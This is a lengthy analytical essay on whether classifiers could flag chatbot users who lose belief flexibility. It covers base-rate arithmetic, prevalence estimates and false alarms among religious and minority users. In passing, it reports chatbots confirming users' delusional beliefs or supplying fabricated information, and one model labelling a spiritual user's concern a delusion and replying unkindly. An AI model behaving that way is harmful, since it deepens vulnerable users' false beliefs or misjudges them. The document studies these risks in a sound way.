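In OpenAI's tests with several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. The announcement does not give the starting rates. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 30 to 45 percent, which would leave 55 percent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave 10 percent unsafe.

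The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Belief flexibility might be harder to summarize accurately. "User has expressed an intention to hurt himself" is a useful note even without his exact words, but "User believes a van is watching his house" would fit both the first week and the fourth, because it leaves out the doubt he has since lost. A useful summary would have to record what he wrote when someone suggested that the van was a plumber's.

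### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic also treats suicide and delusions differently. A classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and can trigger a banner with sources of help. For delusions, the company describes tests of how its models behave but doesn't mention a classifier that flags users.

Its research on live traffic goes further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could distort the user's view of reality, lead the user to hand over moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over important decisions. The analysis used two classifiers:

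1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as ordinary programming. It passed on 110,233 of them, about 7 percent.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on each of seven scales. Three of the scales cover the kinds of distortion, and four cover circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as vulnerability.

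Sharma and colleagues found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140. The resemblance to OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a coincidence, since OpenAI counted users with signs of illness, not conversations in which the user's beliefs might become distorted.

To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations in the main sample. The evidence that the ratings are accurate therefore comes from separate checks on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. In one check of 5,000 conversations, the small model screened out about 12 percent of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It screened out 78 percent of the feedback conversations overall, compared with 93 percent of the main sample, so it may have missed a different share of the serious cases in the main sample.

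### Rating the conversation, not the user

Ratings on the reality distortion scale depend mainly on what the chatbot does. A conversation rates "none" if the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings, and "severe" if it confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. If the man with the van dismissed ten good objections in his fourth week, the conversation could still rate "none", because the chatbot had behaved well. A conversation from his first week, when he could still doubt, might rate "severe" if the chatbot told him that he was under surveillance and he didn't object.

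Under the instructions, the severity rating is generally lower when the user pushes back against the chatbot, because this suggests independent thinking. That is reasonable when the chatbot is endorsing a conspiracy. But it could mislead a flexibility monitor when the chatbot is right, because pushing back may then be the inflexibility that the monitor is meant to detect.

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus 4.5 also used a second rubric to judge whether distortion had actually occurred. This rubric comes closer to measuring the user's state of mind. "That makes sense" and "I'll think about that" show only that the user is considering an idea, while "I'm convinced now" counts as evidence of a changed belief. If the evidence is unclear, the rating defaults to "unknown". The model found actual distortion of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations.

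This distinction would be useful in any monitor because it would stop a program from treating politeness as belief, but it doesn't measure flexibility. Someone who writes "I was wrong before, now I know the truth" has just changed their mind, and the sentence doesn't show whether they could change it back. The rubric also requires the belief to be false or unfounded, so the model has to assess whether it is.

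There is little evidence that the second rubric is accurate. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the model's answers matched their own on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many false detections when they scanned a larger dataset. That would rule out a high false positive rate, but a rate of one in 5,000 would be easy to overlook and could account for about two-fifths of the 0.048 percent.

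Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over time. They describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement. In the separate feedback data, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated positively more often than average. A company that relied on complaints to find these users would therefore miss many of them.

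### Why "within one level" is weak support for an alarm

The study's main accuracy figure is that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. The model matched the human exactly in 260 cases, was off by one level in 77 and by more in 13.

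With only four levels, a rating can easily fall within one level of the right answer. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever the human rater chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". Severe reality distortion potential is so rare in live traffic that this program would be within one level more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though it can't tell one conversation from another.

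An alarm also needs a cut-off, and the "within one level" standard counts one-level errors across that cut-off as successes. If the alarm goes off at "severe", these errors are false alarms when a moderate conversation is rated severe and misses when a severe one is rated moderate.

Such errors could change the results considerably. The study's analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, and about 6,000 of them must have been rated moderate. If 6,000 conversations really were moderate and the model rated one in ten of them as severe, those 600 errors would make up more than half of the roughly 1,140 severe ratings. The true error rate at this boundary could be higher or lower, and 50 conversations are far too few to establish it.

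### How many alarms would be right

The following formula gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the problem:

**positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))**

The calculations below use OpenAI's 0.07 percent as the prevalence, which gives 700 real cases per million users. The 90 percent sensitivity and all the specificities are assumptions, since nobody has published these figures for a flexibility monitor.

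| Assumed specificity | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 630 | 49,965 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A monitor with 99 percent specificity would wrongly flag only one in a hundred healthy people, yet about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. OpenAI reports 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so such a monitor would raise about 9 million false alarms a week.

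Improving sensitivity so that the monitor caught all 700 cases instead of 630 would raise its positive predictive value only from 5.9 to 6.5 percent at 99 percent specificity. Most of the gain has to come from flagging fewer healthy people. For half of the alarms to be right, specificity would have to reach about 99.94 percent.

No measure of flexibility discussed so far comes close to this. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the best of the Maudsley questions identified 82 percent of patients with delusions as inflexible, but also 38 percent of healthy participants. If those rates held for a million users, only about one alarm in 660 would be correct. The 38 percent figure comes from just 30 people, but even if the rate were 10 percent, more than 99 percent of alarms would be false.

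The base rate for lost flexibility may also be lower than 0.07 percent. If only half of OpenAI's cases were inflexible, as Ward and Garety's figure for people with delusions would suggest, 99 percent specificity would give a positive predictive value of 3 percent. The rate could instead be higher, because many people have rigid beliefs without showing signs of psychosis or mania. A company would then have to decide which of those beliefs it has a legitimate reason to detect.

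A monitor could raise the share of its alarms that are correct by checking only users at higher risk. In a group where 1 percent had the problem, a monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would be correct in 48 percent of its alarms. But the company would need a reliable way to find such a group, and the monitor would miss anyone with the problem outside it.

### The prevalence estimate has the same problem

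The calculations above treat 0.07 percent as the true prevalence, but OpenAI's estimate itself comes from an imperfect detector. If the figure is simply the share of users flagged, it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. The announcement does not explain whether the company corrected for either. With a known sensitivity and specificity, the correction is straightforward:

**true prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

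If the detector has 90 percent sensitivity and 99.95 percent specificity, its false positive rate is 0.05 percent. The true prevalence is then (0.0007 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0005), or about 0.022 percent. Of the 700 users flagged per million, about 200 would be real cases and 500 would be false alarms. The detector would miss about 22 other real cases.

| Assumed specificity | False alarms among 700 flagged users | True prevalence |
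|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.078% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 0.067% |
| 99.95% | about 500 | 0.022% |
| 99.93% | about 700 | 0% |

The estimate of 0.07 percent could be nearly right or about three times too high, depending on whether the detector wrongly flags one healthy user in 10,000 or five. Researchers would have to check at least 10,000 healthy users carefully to tell these two rates apart with any confidence. If the detector wrongly flagged seven in 10,000, a specificity of 99.93 percent, it would produce the same estimate even if nobody were ill.

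The estimate could also be too low. If the detector raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true prevalence would be 0.14 percent. The detector could easily miss people who hide a delusion or mention it without distress.

These possibilities matter when people convert the percentage into a headcount. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies it by 800 million weekly users and concludes that about 560,000 people could be showing psychotic symptoms each week. If specificity were 99.95 percent, the number would be about 178,000. That is still many people, but the gap between the two numbers shows that the headline figure is a weak estimate of how many are affected.

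If the 0.07 percent is a raw count of flags, the detector's false positive rate is no higher than about 0.07 percent. A detector with 99 percent specificity would have flagged more than 1 percent of users. But OpenAI's detector looks for signs of an emergency, and people who aren't ill presumably show those far less often than they dismiss an objection, so a flexibility monitor can't be assumed to have the same specificity.

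Hospital data can't establish the true figure because they don't measure the same thing as OpenAI's data. The Vanderbilt researchers identified psychosis worsened by chatbot use in 0.013 percent of mental health patients. OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania in any user, whatever the cause, including people who were ill before they opened an account. The hospital records also suggest that many correctly detected cases of psychosis would not involve harm from a chatbot. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the researchers found 28 patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use and 17 others with psychosis whose chatbot use was ordinary.

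### Screening every week

A specificity of 99.9 percent applies to one round of screening. If a company screened its users every week and the errors were independent from week to week, a healthy person would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999⁵²). At 99 percent specificity, the chance would be 41 percent.

In practice the errors would not be independent, because someone who always writes bluntly might set off the monitor every week. At the extreme, the same 0.1 percent of healthy users would receive all the false alarms, 52 each per year, which would be much worse for them than an occasional false alarm. Whether or not the errors are independent, a monitor with 99.9 percent specificity would produce about 52,000 false alarms a year for every million users.

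Repeated screening also gives the monitor more chances to catch real cases. A monitor that detects half of them in any given week would catch 94 percent within four weeks if its misses were independent. A company could therefore accept a lower weekly sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms. It could also require an alarm in two consecutive weeks, but this would not remove false alarms that recur every week, such as those set off by a user who spends three months writing a thriller about surveillance.

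Early detection is harder still, because fewer people lose flexibility in a given week than are inflexible during it. Suppose that 0.07 percent of users are inflexible at any time and that each episode lasts ten weeks. About 0.007 percent of users, or 70 per million, would enter an episode each week. If a monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity had to flag them that same week, only 5.9 percent of its alarms would be correct. To match the earlier monitor's share of correct alarms, it would need a tenth as many false positives. Allowing several weeks for detection would ease the problem, but the warning would come later.

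### Adding a second check

Companies can check flagged conversations again before acting on them. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table starts from the monitor with 99 percent specificity and assumes the second check keeps 90 percent of the real cases.

| Second check | True alarms left per million | False alarms left per million | Positive predictive value |
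|---|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| Wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms | 567 | 100 | 85% |
| Wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 567 | 4,997 | 10% |

The 85 percent result holds only if the two checks make independent errors, meaning that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about a healthy person whom the monitor has flagged than about any other healthy person. Even if each check has a specificity of 99 percent when tested separately, the second could easily confirm half of the monitor's false alarms if both tend to be wrong about the same conversations.

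Two language models reading the same transcript would probably share many errors. If the man pastes in a chapter of his thriller without explanation, both models receive the same paranoid sentences, and neither is told that they are fiction. Anthropic's two-stage system does not show how much a second model would help, because its first model was used mainly to save money. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this screening may also have reduced false positives, but they did not formally test this.

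A useful second check would need information that the first one lacked, such as earlier conversations in which the man discussed his plot, or his answer when asked whether the text is fiction. Even a careful rereading of the same transcript would provide neither.

Human reviewers might make different errors from a program. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes using both automated detection and trained human reviewers for some risks on teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's. But people who only read a transcript can also lack the context they need, as did the psychologists who labelled the audio diaries.

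The number of flags would also be a problem. At 99 percent specificity, 900 million users would generate about 9.6 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 20,000 full-time reviewers. At 99.9 percent specificity, it would still need about 3,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the existing review team as a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

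## Studies of culture and religion as sources of false alarms

A reviewer with only a transcript and five minutes would also have to decide how to interpret religious statements. Suppose that in a flagged conversation, Grace, who attends a Pentecostal church, tells the chatbot that she heard God tell her to train as a nurse. The chatbot suggests that the voice may have been her own thoughts. She replies, "I know His voice. Nothing could change my mind."

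Grace would do badly in the Maudsley interview. She is completely convinced, denies that she could be mistaken and has no other explanation. If the interviewer asked her to suppose that a brain scan had traced the voice to her own inner speech, she might say that God can speak through a brain. That answer would score as inflexible because it fits the evidence into her belief. She would also do poorly on the Brown scale's items on fixed ideas and attempts to disprove the belief. The man with the van would give much the same answers in his fourth week.

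Psychiatrists would still not call Grace's belief a delusion, because articles of faith are exempt. According to *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation, the DSM now requires bizarre delusions to be "implausible and not understandable to same-culture peers". Grace's congregation would understand her belief. The flexibility items contain no such exemption, so a company that measured flexibility to avoid judging people's beliefs would still have to decide whose inflexibility to treat as a warning sign.

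### Telling faith from delusion

Clinicians look for several marks that might separate Grace from someone who is ill. Most of them concern her life outside the chat.

| Mark | Grace | What a transcript can show |
|---|---|---|
| Other people share the belief | Her congregation expects God to speak to people | Only what she happens to write about her church |
| Distress | The message comforts her | Often visible, but some people with delusions are calm and some devout people are frightened |
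| Loss of function | She works, sleeps and pays her rent | Little, unless she mentions a lost job or writes all night |
| Departure from the group's teaching | A calling to nursing is ordinary in her church | Part of it. A language model may know the doctrine but not what her pastor preaches |

Suppose Grace wrote instead that God had told her to stop eating until the world repented, and that her pastor was worried about her. The pastor's worry would be the most useful fact in the transcript, because it comes from someone who shares her faith and still finds the message strange. But the monitor would have this information only because Grace mentioned it.

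It isn't always clear which community should judge. A Western meditator's peers might be family members who find the practice baffling or teachers who have seen such experiences before, and someone who learned to meditate from an app may have no teacher. The exemption also sets no minimum size for a subculture. If a few thousand people online believe that their chatbots have become conscious, each can point to peers who share the belief.

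Cook (2015), in *Religious psychopathology*, reviewed 55 publications on religious delusions and hallucinations. Cook found the studies hard to compare because there were no agreed criteria, but the frequency of religious delusions clearly varied with time and place.

### Surveys of religious and spiritual groups

The best-known comparison of believers and patients is *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations* (1999). Peters, Day and colleagues gave two delusion questionnaires, one of them the Peters inventory, to Hare Krishnas, Druids, Christians, non-religious people and psychiatric inpatients with delusions. The Hare Krishnas and Druids could not be distinguished from the inpatients by the number of items they endorsed or by their conviction, but they were significantly less distressed and preoccupied. The Christians scored no higher than the non-religious group on any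 measure.

Emmanuelle Peters summarised the idea behind the inventory as "It is not what you believe but how you believe it" (quoted in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*). This seems to favour measuring flexibility over content, but conviction is also part of how someone believes, and it did not separate the groups. Distress and preoccupation separated them better, but neither is the same as flexibility.

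A more recent Austrian study, *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs* (Hinterbuchinger, Koch and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It recruited people at an esoteric fair, after Catholic services and at meetings of a sceptics' society. The 159 participants filled in a 16-item questionnaire that clinics use to screen for psychosis risk among people seeking help.

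| Group | Participants | Average score (0 to 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in esotericism and the paranormal | 43 | 6.86 |
| Religious believers | 41 | 3.38 |
| Sceptics | 75 | 3.43 |

Clinics commonly use a cut-off of 6, so the average visitor in the esoteric group would have screened positive. Compared with everyone else, this group had 5.1 times the odds of having sensed an unseen person or force, and 3.7 times the odds of seeing special meanings in things such as shop windows. Its members were not significantly more likely to feel that others had it in for them. The three groups did not differ in how much their experiences distressed them.

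Hinterbuchinger and colleagues did not interview anyone, so they can't tell whether the esoteric group had unusual experiences or was reporting ideas its subculture accepts. An astrologer who looks for signs in everyday events could honestly endorse the item about special meanings. The sample was also small, and participants may have belonged to more than one group.

*Psychotic experiences and religiosity* covers 25,542 adults in 18 countries who took part in the World Mental Health Surveys. About 86 percent had a religious affiliation, and they were neither more nor less likely to report psychotic experiences than those without one. Among those with an affiliation, greater religiosity was associated with more such experiences on four of the five measures, with odds ratios from 1.3 to 1.9. The link remained after adjusting for mental disorders.

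These differences are modest. *Health Conditions and Psychotic Experiences* estimates that around 7 percent of people have had a psychotic experience at some point in their lives. If that were the rate among less religious people, the odds ratios would imply roughly 9 to 13 percent among more religious people. The surveys asked about both at the same time, so they can't show whether faith leads to unusual experiences or the reverse. In another analysis of 18 countries, about a third of those affected had had only one experience and another third had had between two and five, so someone who tells a chatbot about hearing a voice may be describing the only time it happened.

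All three studies suggest that comparing religious with non-religious users is the wrong way to check a monitor for false alarms. A company that did this might find no difference and conclude that its monitor was fair, even though the false alarms were concentrated among Hare Krishnas, Druids, astrologers and the unusually devout.

In *Affective reactions to auditory hallucinations in psychotic, evangelical and control groups*, Davies, Griffin and Vice (2001) found a similar gradient in hearing voices, which was most common among psychotic outpatients, less common among evangelical Christians and least common among controls. Religious practice may also make such experiences less distressing. In *Religiosity and Psychotic Experiences*, Woodruff, Khaled and colleagues (2022) found that private religious practice among Muslim students at Qatar University was associated with less distress from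 hallucinations, although other aspects of religiosity had mixed effects.

Believers were not asked in any of these surveys whether they could be mistaken or how they would react to contrary evidence. The share of devout people who would fail the flexibility items is therefore unknown and could be much larger than the share who score highly on a delusion inventory.

### Whether a score means the same thing in another country

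A questionnaire can produce different averages in two countries even if people in both have the same experiences. One item in the Community Assessment of Psychic Experiences, a 42-item questionnaire, asks whether people ever feel under the control of some power other than themselves. A religious student might take this as a question about God, while a secular one might think of hypnosis or madness.

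Statisticians call the absence of such differences measurement invariance, and they test for it in three steps:

1. The items should group together in the same way in each country.
2. Each item should be equally closely linked to the underlying trait.
3. People with the same level of the trait should give the same average answer to each item, wherever they live.

Researchers can compare averages only if at least most items pass the third step. In *Cultural differences in positive psychotic experiences*, Vermeiden, Janssens and colleagues (2019) ran these tests on the questionnaire's 20 items about experiences such as hearing voices or suspecting a conspiracy. The answers came from 885 psychology students in the Netherlands, Nigeria and Norway, none of whom had a history of psychotic disorder. Only two groups of items, those on paranoia and "strange experiences", passed, and only in part.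 The overall averages, on a scale from 1 to 4, were 1.98 in Nigeria, 1.37 in the Netherlands and 1.31 in Norway, but it is not known how much of that gap is real.

Vermeiden and colleagues expected the Nigerian students to be less distressed by their experiences because Nigerian culture is more accepting of such experiences. On the items that could be compared, the Nigerian students were about as distressed as the Dutch students and more distressed than the Norwegians. This weakens the case for using low distress as a reason not to flag culturally accepted beliefs, since people can be upset by an experience that those around them consider normal. The comparison is imperfect because the Nigerian students filled in paper forms in class and the others answered online.

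A flexibility score would need the same tests. In some settings, people say "I could be wrong, of course" out of politeness rather than doubt, and a user who never contradicts an authority may agree with every objection the chatbot raises without changing their mind. A company could fairly easily collect enough data to run the first two steps on chat scores. The third step requires knowing that users in two countries are equally flexible, which again depends on finding a fair interview.

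### Diagnosis of Black and migrant patients

Even interviewers, who can ask follow-up questions, make errors that depend on a patient's background. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 55 American studies and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for white people. The figure was 1.77 in studies that used structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions, and 2.43 in the others. That difference was not statistically significant, so standard questions may help a little but don't remove the gap. Asking every chatbot user the same question about belief flexibility would therefore not guarantee equal treatment.

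The strongest evidence of misdiagnosis comes from studies in which experts judged patients without knowing their race, because a difference in diagnoses alone doesn't prove error. In *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders* (2003), researchers interviewed 195 Black and white patients admitted with psychotic symptoms, transcribed the interviews and removed ethnic cues. Two psychiatrists made diagnoses from the edited transcripts and medical records. Among the 79 patients they diagnosed with a mood disorder, such as bipolar disorder, Black men were significantly more likely than the others to have received a diagnosis in the schizophrenia group from people who had met them.

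A larger study of the same kind, *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*, included 610 patients at six American medical centres. The odds of a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, after controlling for the blinded experts' diagnoses of mood disorder. According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), the editors removed names, places, and any phrasing or syntax that might reveal a patient's ethnicity. A chat monitor would process these cues unless its designers removed them too.

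Hiding ethnicity might still not equalise the scores. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) notes that Black and white patients in the six-centre study had similar ratings for depression and mania, but that Black patients were rated higher for hallucinations and delusions. It attributes this to clinicians giving psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients and mood symptoms too little. The paper's own data, from clinics in New Jersey, fit this explanation. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19 percent) screened positive for fairly severe depression, compared with 2 of 80 white patients (3 percent). The numbers are very small and a positive screen is not a diagnosis, but they suggest a risk for a monitor that scores beliefs and ignores mood, because it would leave out the symptoms that clinicians seem to have neglected.

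Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in illness. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson told Psychiatric Times (2026) about a national household survey, based on structured interviews by clinicians, that found schizophrenia-spectrum disorders were more common among Black and multiracial adults than among white adults. The researchers connected this difference to social inequities. If the difference is real, a monitor that flagged equal shares of every group would miss more cases in some groups than in others.

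The diagnostic studies also complicate validation, because researchers would judge a flexibility score by comparing it with clinicians' ratings. If clinicians rate some groups more harshly, a monitor that reproduced this bias would look more accurate than a fairer one.

### Reassessment with a cultural interview

Psychiatrists have tried to reduce such errors by asking patients how they and their community understand the problem. *Using the Cultural Formulation to Resolve Uncertainty in Diagnoses of Psychosis* (2012) describes ten years of work at a specialist service in Montreal. A psychiatrist or psychologist assessed each patient with help from interpreters and "culture brokers" (people who know both cultures). A team then discussed the case. Most of the 323 patients were immigrants or refugees.

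| Diagnosis at referral | Patients | Changed by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic disorder | 70 | 34 (49%) to a non-psychotic disorder or none |
| Non-psychotic disorder or none | 253 | 12 (5%) to a psychotic disorder |

If the service was right, only about half of the referring clinicians' psychosis diagnoses were correct. It may not have been, since there is no gold standard for such assessments and nobody followed the patients up. The referring clinicians also already suspected a cultural problem or wanted help with one, so the 49 percent can't be applied to clinics in general.

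The label "non-psychotic" can also mislead. Four of the 34 patients were rediagnosed with major depression with psychotic features, which can include delusions. Only two had no psychiatric disorder, and many of the others had depression or post-traumatic stress, so most of these apparent false alarms about psychosis concerned people who did need help, though of a different kind. Referring clinicians also missed psychosis in 12 of the 48 patients who ended with a psychotic diagnosis, so assuming that every unfamiliar belief is cultural would leave ill people untreated.

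*A different lens on diagnosis* (Claus, Sabbe and colleagues, 2025) is a Belgian study of 63 asylum seekers. A panel made diagnoses from standard clinical information, then reconsidered them after hearing each patient's answers to the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions published with the DSM. The panel diagnosed six people with psychotic disorders at first and none afterwards. Five of the six then received a diagnosis related to trauma or stress. The study had no comparison group, and the panel included an expert in cultural psychiatry who knew what the study was about, so the panel's expectations may have influenced some of the revisions.

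*The misdiagnose of psychosis and its implications in some cultures* (Carreño Glaria, 2025) reports a similar problem among Médecins Sans Frontières patients in countries such as South Sudan and Chad who had hallucinations after violence or displacement. It relies on clinical observation and gives no error rate.

The interviews in Belgium took three 90-minute sessions, and 58 of the 63 participants needed an interpreter. A chatbot could translate and ask a user how people at home would explain an experience, but it could not consult the family as the Montreal service did. Even careful questions can make people suspicious, and one adult withdrew from the Belgian study because of how personal the questions were.

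### How language models label religious statements

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often language models mistake religious, spiritual or minority-culture statements for delusions. The closest evidence is a single example in *Lost in Delusion*. The simulated user is a Latina woman interested in holistic spirituality, whose mother is ill. She thinks the doctors are giving up on her mother's spirit, wants to try sage and lavender oil, and disagrees with her sister about it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled this a delusion with high confidence and recommended challenging it. The chatbot then asked her why she thought the doctors were giving up.

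The example shows that the error can happen and how it can lead to an unkind reply. But the same model wrongly flagged most messages from distressed users who weren't delusional, so the example doesn't show that it was biased against her spirituality. It might have treated a user who quarrelled with her sister about a care home just as badly.

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarises two studies of related biases in mental health. In one, ten models handled differences in age and gender fairly well, but their performance varied with religion and nationality. In the other, four models read psychiatric case descriptions that omitted, implied or stated the patient's race. Their diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but their treatment recommendations often changed if the patient was African American. A monitor could similarly give two users the same score but recommend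 a welfare check for one and a helpline link for the other.

Tests that deal with religion directly tend to measure something else. *Measuring Spiritual Values and Bias of Large Language Models* (2024) gave models questionnaires about spirituality and found that their answers varied widely instead of leaning secular as expected. The more religious models tended to be better at detecting hate speech against religions. It is unknown whether they would also be more lenient towards Grace.

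The missing test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write a statement such as "My grandmother, who died in March, warned me in a dream not to travel", and vary only what the model is told about the user's background. They could then add signs of illness, such as a week without sleep, to check that the model still detected them when the user was religious. The test would need about 860 healthy users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2 percent and 0.5 percent. Real conversations would be better than invented ones, because the people who write test cases may not know how believers talk.

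Better instructions might reduce the errors. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, models given more detailed instructions assigned the wrong type of delusion less often. A rule about accepted religious beliefs could also help, though the study did not test one.

Exempting all religious talk would go too far, because a monitor that ignored everything spiritual would have skipped much of the logs of two participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. One started by asking for career advice, but the conversations later turned to spiritual life and romance, with repeated references to "divinity" and "goddess", and the user began planning a wedding with a character played by the chatbot. The other came to identify the chatbot with a mystical being from religious or mystical texts.

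### Politics, conspiracy theories and justified mistrust

Political convictions have no exemption as explicit as the one for articles of faith, but they raise the same problem. An activist who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it is tyranny, may say that no evidence could change her mind. She may be right, because her belief is largely moral, and facts about foetal development or maternal deaths need not settle it. Scoring her as inflexible would treat a disagreement about values as a failure to weigh evidence, and a company that did so would also be sorting its customers by how strongly they hold their political views.

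Conspiracy theories are closer to delusions because they make factual claims, often about hidden enemies. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, the Peters inventory covers persecution and suspiciousness along with religiosity and paranormal belief, so it would pick up some people who believe conspiracy theories. Yet many believers in the experiments by Costello and colleagues lowered their ratings after one conversation. Those who didn't may still belong to a community that shares the theory, which clinicians would usually take as a sign of an overvalued idea rather than a delusion. A flag for lost flexibility would therefore mix people who need a doctor with people who spend a lot of time in the same online forum, although the shared belief can still be harmful.

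Justified mistrust is the hardest case because it can look exactly like paranoia. *Psychosis or ‘cultural paranoia?’* (2003) discusses wariness among African Americans as a healthy response to a society they perceive as prejudiced, and describes two men whose doctors at first misdiagnosed them. *Individual Differences and Psychosis-Risk Screening* warns that discrimination, crime or trauma can lead people to endorse items about suspiciousness that, in their case, have little to do with psychosis. It adds that screening tools ask about superstitions, special talents and religious convictions that are normal in some cultures and are occasionally associated with better functioning.

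The earlier van arithmetic shows why background matters. Seeing the van parked outside on three evenings multiplied the man's odds of being under surveillance by 32, which still left it very unlikely. Suppose instead that he is a dissident who fled a country whose agents follow exiles abroad, and that his odds before he saw the van were 1 to 100. The same three evenings raise them to about 1 to 3, a probability of 24 percent. He would be sensible to buy a camera and to doubt a chatbot's suggestion that the van might be a plumber's. His replies might match the original man's word for word, but a scorer who assumed the same starting odds for both would wrongly call him inflexible.

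### How unequal error rates add up

A monitor can look accurate overall and still be much less accurate for a minority. In the table below, 5 percent of users belong to a group with an assumed false positive rate of 2 percent, and everyone else has an assumed rate of 0.5 percent. The last two rows also assume that 0.07 percent of each group has the problem and that the monitor detects 90 percent of those cases.

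| Per million users | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 4,750 |
| Share of all false alarms | 17% | 83% |
| True alarms | about 32 | about 599 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 3% | 11% |

The group receives about 17 percent of the false alarms, more than three times its share of users. Overall specificity is still 99.4 percent, so a company that published only that figure would hide the difference. About 32 in 33 flags on members of the group would be wrong, compared with about 8 in 9 flags on other users.

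The company could use a stricter cut-off for the group alone, but it would have to record or infer users' religion or ethnicity, which many of them would reasonably object to. It could instead raise the cut-off for everyone until the group's false alarm rate fell to 0.5 percent. If scores follow a bell curve of equal width in each group, and people with the problem score alike in both, this would reduce the monitor's sensitivity from 90 to about 78 percent. False alarms in the group would drop from 1,000 to 250. The group's share of all false alarms would rise to about 21 percent, because other users' false alarms would fall even faster. A company therefore has to look at both the number of people wrongly flagged and each group's share.

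### Comparing users with their own past

Measuring change seems to avoid these false alarms. If the monitor compares Grace only with her earlier self, her lifelong certainty that God speaks to her doesn't trigger an alarm. The same is true for a blunt writer or someone who has always distrusted the police. Any bias that raises a person's score by the same amount every week cancels out.

But in avoiding a false alarm, the method can miss a real case. Grace already answers every question about her faith inflexibly, so her score can hardly fall any further. If she became ill and began to believe that God wanted her to starve, the monitor might not detect the change.

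The method also does not remove bias that arises from change itself. Daniel, an invented student, asks a chatbot in January whether the resurrection could be a legend, and weighs several answers. In March he joins a church. By April he writes that Christ has spoken to him and that nothing could make him doubt it. His flexibility score falls from 60 to 11 percent, the same drop as for the man with the van. He also writes about little else, gets up at four to pray and has stopped seeing some of his old friends.

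The monitor would have measured Daniel correctly, since he really has become less willing to consider that he is wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of users a year go through a conversion, a political awakening or something similar, which is about 190 people per million each week. If 70 per million enter a delusional episode in the same week, as in the earlier illustration, even a monitor that detected every loss of flexibility without error would be right about illness in only 27 percent of its alarms. The 1 percent is a guess, but the problem remains unless these changes are far rarer than delusional episodes.

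Exempting converts would be unsafe because sudden religious belief can also be a symptom. *Delusional disorders with religious content* (Borisova, Kopeyko et al., 2021) examined 225 inpatients in Russia who had schizophrenia with delusions. Seventy had religious delusions, and almost half of these 70 had behaved destructively because of them. Religious delusions were significantly more common in non-believers. The published summary doesn't give the criteria for classifying patients as non-believers, but the result is a reason not to assume that new faith in a previously secular person is always a conversion.

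We seem to lack evidence on how belief flexibility changes during an ordinary religious conversion. *Different facets of religiosity and their longitudinal associations with psychotic-like experiences* (Misiak and Maciaszek, 2025) surveyed 5,099 people and reassessed 3,275 of them six to seven months later, but it measured religiosity and unusual experiences, not willingness to reconsider a belief. A study that repeatedly asked new converts the Maudsley questions could at least show how much healthy people's answers change.

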